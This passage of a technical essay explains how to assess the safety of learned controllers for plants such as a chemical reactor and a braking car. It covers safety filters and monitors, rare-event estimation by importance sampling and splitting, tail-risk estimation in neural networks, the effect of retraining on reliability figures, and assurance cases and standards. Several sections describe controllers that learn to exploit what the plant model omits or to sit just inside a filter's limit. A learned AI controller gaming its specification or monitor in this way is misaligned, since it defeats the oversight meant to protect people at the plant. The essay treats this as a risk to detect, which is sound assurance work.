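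$$\frac{\theta d_0}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\theta=1$, $d_0=10$ and $\sigma=2$, this is 1.25 nats. (Each nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7.) For a run of 1,000 steps, Saligrama allows a one-in-a-million chance of violating safety, and committing reliably at that level takes about 13.8 nats. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the limit on the evidence stays the same however many steps the controller spreads its commands over. A healthy device could earn 1,000 if commands can go up to 1, but a controller that stays within the worn device's reserve can earn only 100.

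Braking is a more favourable case because hard braking is safe and also reveals how well the brakes work, so the controller can repeat the test until it has enough evidence. Saligrama proves that in this case the controller's average loss per step, compared with a controller that knows the brakes from the start, shrinks towards zero. The reactor may be more like the worn device, since the clearest evidence of the gel effect comes from high concentrations. Its engineers can avoid the problem by first measuring the reaction rate in a small laboratory reactor.

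### Margins, monitors and fallbacks

The usual way to make a barrier function robust is to tighten its condition by the largest effect a disturbance could have, which requires a known limit on the disturbance. *Safe Learning Control with Optimality and Stability Guarantees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a barrier function that doesn't require this limit to be known. It requires a correction that grows without limit as the plant nears the boundary, so the correction eventually outweighs any bounded disturbance. However, the proof puts no limit on the strength of the control action. A car whose brakes are fully on can't brake harder, so in practice the engineer still needs to estimate the worst-case disturbance.

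Engineers can use a smaller margin if they also check observations against the model during operation, as Ammann proposes. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* describes monitors that do this and switch to a fallback if the observations and the model disagree. The monitors are derived from the same formal model as the safety proof. Mitsch also suggests comparing how close the controller comes to the safety limit in simulation and in operation. If it comes closer in operation, conditions may differ from those in training.

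A monitor can detect a false assumption only if the plant does something that reveals it. A car braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, slows equally well on wet and dry roads. The wet road's reduced grip shows only when the car brakes hard, and if the first hard stop is an emergency stop for something 25 metres ahead, the warning comes too late. Switching to the fallback doesn't help, because it can do no better than brake fully. Occasional hard braking with plenty of room ahead would reveal the problem in time, and so might a sensor that detects water on the road.

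The margin also has to cover the time needed for takeover. At 20 metres per second, each half-second of delay adds 10 metres to the stopping distance. The collision-avoidance tests described earlier assumed a five-second delay for pilots, and a person who took that long to respond would add 100 metres. So a human operator can't serve as the fallback for a controller that runs close to its limits, but could still decide whether to restart the system after an automatic stop.

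A fallback may also be least effective when the filter has to use it. The reactor's obvious fallback is full cooling, but a hot day can both cause the emergency and weaken the cooling. A separate supply of inhibitor, a chemical that stops polymer chains from growing, would not depend on the cooling water. Engineers can test a fallback by starting it from the worst states the filter allows, under the disturbances most likely to have caused them.

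Sometimes no safe action is left, so a filter that can choose only among safe actions has no options. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a filter to minimise the worst harm it predicts in this situation. They tested it on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to stay clear of a nearby person. After a light push, the robot regained its balance. After a strong one, it gave up balancing and fell away from the person. In a walking task, the robot had a safety rate of 99.95 per cent with the filter and earned 97 per cent of the reward it earned without it. Zhang and colleagues note that the filter relies on a learned estimate of harm and provides no formal guarantee.

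How often the filter intervenes can be a useful warning sign. *Learning When to Act* (2026) studies controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. When the waiting time was fixed in a pendulum task, the filter intervened on 80.6 per cent of steps, and the system behaved much like a conventional LQR controller. A success rate from such a test is weak evidence of how well the learned controller performs, because the filter intervened on most steps. If the filter intervenes more often during service, the plant or its surroundings may have changed.

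A low intervention rate is harder to interpret. It may come from a cautious controller, from one that has learned to stay just inside the filter's limit, or from a filter that is too permissive. On a wet road, the filter that assumes strong brakes doesn't intervene while the car closes from 50 metres to 25, although the car can no longer stop in time. Engineers therefore need to record how close the plant comes to the limit as well as how often the filter acts.

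## Estimating the probability of failure and judging the evidence

An assessor deciding whether a learned controller may run a plant needs to know how often the controller, its filter and its fallback will fail together. Tests can measure this rate directly when failures are fairly common. Failures in safety-critical systems must be too rare to measure this way, so the assessor has to rely on calculations from a model of the plant, and the controller may have learned to exploit what that model omits.

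### What failure-free testing shows

Suppose a controller completes $n$ independent test runs without failing. If its true failure probability per run is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n$$

A thousand failure-free runs therefore give a bound of 0.3 per cent. One failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$. The same rule applies to hours of continuous operation, so a bound of $10^{-9}$ per hour requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years.

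Two papers from 1993 explain why no test plan avoids this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Butler and Finelli also examine whether testers can fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six recorded stages of bug removal. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

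Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, start from the assessor's beliefs. Someone with no prior opinion about the failure rate, who then sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, should give the system a probability of

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

of surviving another $t$ hours. After 1,000 good hours, the odds of another 1,000 are even, but the chance of another billion is one in a million. An assessor can reach greater confidence only by starting with it, and needs scientific grounds for doing so.

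Ten thousand copies of a simulator, each running a hundred times faster than the plant, can complete 3 billion hours of testing in 125 days. The results put an upper bound only on how often the controller fails in the simulator, which can't produce failures from effects it leaves out.

The runs also have to be independent and representative. A thousand hours of tests in one cool month include no hot afternoons, and a thousand runs on one batch of feed provide little evidence about other batches.

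### Importance sampling

If failures do occur in the simulator, plain sampling estimates their probability as the fraction of $N$ runs that fail. The relative error of this estimate, meaning its standard error divided by the true probability, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

For $p=10^{-6}$, a relative error of 10 per cent takes 100 million runs, which produce about 100 failures.

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulations and corrects for this afterwards. The tester draws the disturbances $x$ from a proposal distribution $q(x)$ instead of their real distribution $p_0(x)$, and weights each failure by the ratio of the two:

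$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_0(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,I(x_i)$$

Here $I(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reactor fails only when impure feed and a cooling fault coincide, and each independently affects one run in 1,000, so the true failure probability is $10^{-6}$. If the tester independently puts each problem into half of the runs, a quarter of the runs fail, and each failure has a weight of $10^{-6}/0.25$, or $4\times10^{-6}$. Then 300 runs, with about 75 failures, give a relative error of 10 per cent.

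This saving requires knowing which conditions cause failure. Suppose the reactor also fails on extremely hot days, which affect one run in 100,000, and the tester's proposal includes no hot days. The true failure probability is $1.1\times10^{-5}$, but the estimate stays near $10^{-6}$, about one-eleventh of the true value. The calculated error also stays at 10 per cent, because none of the 300 runs includes a hot-day failure.

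Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, state that the proposal must be able to produce every failure that can really happen. This tester breaks that condition, and barely meeting it would be little better. If the tester includes hot days with ordinary feed and cooling in one run in ten million, the estimate is right on average, but 300 runs will almost certainly contain no such day. If they do contain one, that run has a weight of 100 and the estimate jumps to about 33 per cent.

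An estimate can have infinite variance even when its proposal covers the whole failure region, as Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*. This happens, for example, if the real disturbance follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the proposal is a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5. The variance depends on the squares of the weights, and far from the centre the squares grow faster than the proposal's probability density shrinks. Lorek and colleagues restrict their proposals to prevent this, but add that a finite variance doesn't guarantee a stable estimate from a limited number of runs.

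The problem is harder for controllers because a run has many steps and the ratios at each step are multiplied to give the weight. If the ratio at each step is 1.1, the weight after 100 steps is about 14,000. Delecki and colleagues reduce the problem with a neural network that chooses each disturbance according to the current state. In their pendulum example, the network learned to push the pendulum further in the direction it was already leaning.

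### A guaranteed bound and its cost

A simple safeguard is to draw only a fraction $\alpha$ of the runs from the risky proposal and the rest from the real distribution. No weight can then exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this limit to derive an upper bound that holds with probability at least $1-\beta$:

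$$p\;\le\;\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat v\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\hat v$ is the sample variance of the weighted results. At 95 per cent confidence, the last term is always more than $8.6/N$. A guarantee of one in a million by this formula therefore takes over 8 million runs, however good the proposal is. Importance sampling can produce an accurate estimate from a few hundred runs, but this guarantee costs more than failure-free testing, because it also has to allow for failures that the proposal seldom produces.

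Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on two simulated systems with conventional controllers. In the first, one car follows another, and a simple model that assumes braking at 8 metres per second squared gives the set of starting distances and speeds from which the following car can avoid a collision. With braking at 3 metres per second squared, the car crashed from 0.845 per cent of the starting conditions in the set, all in a thin strip near its boundary. The importance-sampling bound approached this figure faster than the standard bound. In the second system, a drone had to stay within a range of heights. A million runs gave a bound of 0.0138 by importance sampling and 0.0143 by the standard method, and the true value was about 0.0137. This gain was small, and failures in both tests were far more common than would be acceptable in a safety-critical plant.

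The figure of 0.845 per cent is based on the assumption that every starting condition in the set is equally likely. It would be too low for a controller that often brings the car into the dangerous strip.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches a rare failure in stages. For the reactor, a tester might run 1,000 simulations and set the first level at the temperature that the hottest 100 of them reach. The tester restarts from the states in which those 100 crossed the level, using new random disturbances, until there are 1,000 runs again. The hottest 100 of these set the next level, and so on up to a runaway. If $F_1$ to $F_6$ are the events of reaching successive levels, the failure probability is

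$$p=P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots P(F_6\mid F_5)$$

With six stages of probability 0.1, $p$ is $10^{-6}$. With 1,000 runs per stage, each stage has a squared relative error of $0.9/(0.1\times1{,}000)=0.009$. If the stages were independent, the 6,000 runs would give an overall relative error of about $\sqrt{6\times0.009}$, or 23 per cent. Plain sampling needs about 18.5 million runs for the same accuracy.

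Real stages are not independent, because many runs descend from the same few parents. If 1,000 related runs contain only as much information as 250 independent ones, the error doubles to 46 per cent. A tester can measure the error by repeating the whole procedure several times from new random starting points and comparing the answers.

Repeating the estimate doesn't reveal a poor measure of progress. A gel-effect runaway may start in a concentrated tank at an ordinary temperature. If each stage keeps only the hottest runs, it discards the cool, concentrated ones, and every repetition may miss the same failures. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) describes a related fault in subset simulation, a form of the method from structural engineering. When there are several separate kinds of failure, the samples can become trapped near one of them.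 The paper's version keeps samples heading in several directions at every stage.

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) replace the hand-written measure of progress with one learned from labelled examples of normal and failed cases. They tested it on an image classifier and on data from language models, not on controllers. An engineer with a new reactor may also have no failures to label. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), companies that test self-driving systems say that they already use similar staged methods, but that the large number of variables in a traffic scenario limits them.

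### Estimates for learned robot controllers

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, report failure rates for learned robot controllers before and after further training. They train a small network to predict which conditions will lead to failure, and use its predictions to choose training conditions for a second, specialist controller. In operation, the specialist takes over when the predicted risk passes a threshold. For comparison, they also train the original controller further on randomly collected data.

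| Test | Original controller | After training on random data | With the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot on rough ground, simulated | 0.0358% | 0.0357% | 0.0147% |
| Robot arm under random forces, simulated | 5.84% | 3.27% | 2.08% |
| LIBERO, a set of simulated handling tasks | 1.87% | 1.82% | 1.40% |
| RoboTwin, simulated tasks with two arms | 14.40% | 20.70% | 13.30% |
| Real robot arm moving a banana | 11.15% | 18.05% | 3.72% |

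The first and last rows are importance-sampling estimates, and the others are direct counts. Nearly half of the four-legged robot's improvement came from changing the threshold after training. The comparison in the first two rows also favours the specialist because it had more rounds of training.

The result for the real arm looks impressive but rests on very little data. A common measure of how much information weighted trials contain is the effective sample size:

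$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of trial $i$. The 50 real trials had an effective sample size of 12.44. Even 12 ordinary trials without a single failure would leave a 95 per cent upper bound of 22 per cent, so an assessor can't rely on the figure of 3.72. He and colleagues call these estimates imprecise.

### Estimating risk from a network's structure

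All these methods need runs that fail or nearly fail. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes calculating the probability of failure from the network itself, without such runs. The Center studies the safety of advanced AI and is concerned with systems that would behave catastrophically on inputs too rare for any tester to find.

The method joins the network to a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 otherwise. It starts with a probability distribution over inputs and approximates the distribution of the network's internal values one layer at a time. The distribution at the last layer gives an estimate of the probability that the detector outputs 1. The simplest version replaces the true distribution at each layer with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. Another version describes each layer by a set of features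 that vary independently.

In an example from the proposal, the detector outputs 1 only if an action is extreme in 20 particular directions at once. A separate feature of the network controls each direction, and each feature is active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability that the detector outputs 1 is $(1/100)^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, which is far too small to measure by sampling. But if a single cause activates all 20 features together, the probability is one in 100. The normal approximation can also make rare events seem far less likely than they are. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a value at least six standard deviations above the mean is about one in a billion. Under a Student's $t$-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, it is about one in 1,000.

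The Center also acknowledges that the usual way to fit a layer's distribution rewards accuracy on typical inputs, so it may drop a feature that matters only in a catastrophe. Finding a better criterion is one of the proposal's main open questions. In the Center's experiments, the approach had not yet beaten importance sampling. The UK AI Security Institute's *Probabilistic Methods* lists estimating such low probabilities as an open problem and invites new methods for the benchmarks that Wu and Hilton published in 2025.

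Sampling methods have improved. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's weights to make an event more likely, then correct for the change. They tested this on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$, in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

A structural estimate for a controller would also need the distribution of inputs, which depends on both the controller and the plant. An engineer would have to pass that distribution through a model of the plant at every step, and a model without the gel effect would make this estimate unreliable, as it does the others.

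### Why retraining makes an estimate out of date

Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure describes a program in one particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert it into a figure for another. A controller's actions partly determine its environment, so replacing the controller changes the environment too.

Suppose the reactor's old controller ran for ten million hours without a runaway, which gives an upper bound of $3\times10^{-7}$ per hour on its runaway rate. It spent one hour in a million at high concentration, so the record contains only ten such hours. Those ten hours show only that the runaway rate at high concentration is below about 0.3 per hour. If the new controller spends a tenth of its time there, the upper bound on that region's contribution to its runaway rate is about 0.03 per hour, which is 100,000 times the old controller's bound.

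Retraining can also damage behaviour that worked before. In the table above, further training on random data raised the failure rate on RoboTwin from 14.4 to 20.7 per cent and on the real arm from 11.15 to 18.05 per cent. The specialist arrangement repaired 19 of the original controller's failures on RoboTwin but introduced eight new ones. If repairs and new failures were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5 per cent of the time. An assessor needs to examine the eight new failures separately, because a lower total doesn't help if one of them is much more dangerous than the old ones.

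Littlewood and Strigini argue that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make an ordinary program, and that the only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time afterwards. An assessor who adds up failure-free hours across successive versions of a controller assumes that no update made it less reliable.

Choosing a controller by its test results causes a different error. Suppose engineers train 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 3 per cent per run, and test each version 100 times. Each version has a 4.8 per cent chance of passing every test, but there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 will. If the engineers choose a version that passed and report the usual upper bound of $3/n$, here 3 per cent, they cannot claim 95 per cent confidence in it. They can run a new test on the chosen version alone, or allow for the 20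 attempts by using a bound of $6/n$. He et al. warn that the best rates they observed across training rounds may be too optimistic for this reason.

### Building an assurance case

No single test or proof shows whether a controller is safe enough, so assessors combine the evidence in an assurance case, a written argument that connects it to a safety claim. According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit. For the reactor, the claim might be that version 12 of the controller, running with its filter, causes a runaway less than once in ten million hours, for stated ranges of feed purity, production target and cooling-water temperature.

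The argument for this claim needs at least four steps: the plant model includes every important effect the controller can cause, runaways are rare enough in that model, the software and equipment in the plant match those in the tests, and the operating conditions stay within the stated ranges. Rare-event estimates support only the second step, and a proof about the model supports the same step in a different way. DNV, a certification company whose researcher worked with Dietrich and colleagues, acknowledges this limit in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, which describes their bound as conditional on an adequate simulator and the right distribution of operating conditions.

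A short calculation shows where further evidence is worth most. Suppose the estimated runaway rate is $10^{-7}$ per hour if the model is right. The assessor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the model lacks an effect the controller exploits, in which case the rate would be $10^{-3}$. The expected rate is

$$0.99\times10^{-7}+0.01\times10^{-3}\approx10^{-5}$$

Nearly all of the estimated probability of failure comes from doubt about the model. Reducing the simulated rate a hundredfold would barely change the total, while a laboratory measurement that cut the doubt from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would reduce it about tenfold. The 1 per cent is a judgement and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but writing it down at least lets other people challenge it.

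An assessor also has to check whether two protections share a weakness. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were hard for all of them. A controller and a filter designed from the same plant model may fail together for a similar reason. Suppose the controller proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 hours, and the filter misses one dangerous action in 1,000 on average. Multiplying these rates, which assumes independence, gives one accident in a million hours. But if every dangerous proposal comes from the missing gel effect, and the filter's model lacks the effect too, the filter may miss nearly all of them, and the accident rate would then be close to one in 1,000 hours.

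A development method's good record with earlier products gives less assurance about a new one than one might hope. If the method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and the assessor started with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1/12, or about 8 per cent, even on the generous assumption that the new product is like the old ones.

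### What the standards cover

Several standards help engineers organise this evidence, but none of the main ones for vehicles and aircraft appears to specifically require testing whether training has pushed a controller towards an effect its model omits.

ISO 21448 comes closest to addressing this problem because it includes a search for unknown hazardous scenarios. The assessor still has to check where the frequencies of those scenarios came from, since traffic data collected with human drivers will understate how often a condition occurs if the new controller itself causes it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends road-vehicle safety to AI components and covers training data, AI-specific errors and the assurance argument. An engineer can record model exploitation as a cause of error under ISO/PAS 8800, but has to add the comparison of visit frequencies.

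UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, reached its third edition in 2023. It requires a safety case and indicators that show during operation whether the case still holds. An indicator for time spent at high concentration, or for the equivalent on the road, would detect some forms of exploitation if the engineers thought to define one.

In aviation, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked together on ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. Its first version concentrates on networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, so it doesn't cover reinforcement learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also left reinforcement learning for later in the guidance it published in March 2024. EASA began turning its guidance into formal rules with a proposal in November 2025. A developer might train a second network to imitate a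 reinforcement-learned controller and argue that the copy falls within the scope of these documents. The copy would still exploit whatever the original exploited, so the assessor needs to examine how the copy's training examples were produced.

### Questions before acceptance

An assessor can judge the evidence by asking questions that can each be answered from a particular document or test result. If that document or result doesn't exist, the question remains open.

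| Question | Document or test result |
|---|---|
| Which controller, plant, conditions and kind of failure does the claim cover? | Written claim with version numbers, operating ranges and a maximum failure rate |
| Which effects does the specification leave out, and could the controller gain from them? | Assumption record, and policies trained with a bonus for entering each omitted region |
| Does the controller take the plant into states that the records hardly cover? | Visit frequencies of the old and new controllers, side by side |
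| Does a higher score still mean a better result? | Scores and independent measurements at several strengths of training |
| Could the search for failures have found one? | Search log, including the faults that testers planted |
| Does the proof apply to the installed system? | List of the proof's premises, with the processor and compiled code it covers |
| How did the testers estimate the failure rate? | Proposal distribution or splitting levels, largest weight, effective sample size and repeated estimates |
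| Did anyone use the final tests to choose or retrain the controller? | Dated log of every version and test |
| Does the filter catch the dangerous actions this controller proposes? | Tests with and without the filter, in a model that includes the suspected omissions |
| Does the fallback work when the plant needs it? | Fallback runs from the worst states the filter allows, on hot days and with stuck valves |

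Acceptance also needs conditions that reopen the assessment. The engineers and the assessor should agree on them before operation starts, because it is tempting to explain away a warning from a plant that is making money. For the reactor, they might reopen it if:

- engineers retrain the controller or change its reward, its filter or the code that runs it;
- maintenance staff replace a sensor, valve or cooling system with one that behaves differently;
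- operators set a production target or use a feed outside the stated ranges;
- the plant visits high concentrations more often than the assessment assumed;
- measurements leave the range that the model predicts;
- the filter intervenes more often, or the plant runs closer to its limits;
- a failure or near miss occurs, here or at a similar plant, that the assurance case doesn't explain.

Some of these need a numerical threshold. If the assessment assumed one hour in 1,000 at high concentration, the first 1,000 hours might contain two or three such hours by chance. If the hours were independent, five or more would occur by chance in about one in 270 such periods. High-concentration hours tend to come in groups, so the engineers might count separate episodes instead.

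Only part of the assessment needs repeating after the controller is retrained. A laboratory measurement of the gel effect remains valid, and so does a test of the mechanical stop on the feed valve. The visit frequencies, the search for failures and the estimated failure rate apply only to the old controller, and the count of failure-free hours restarts from zero.
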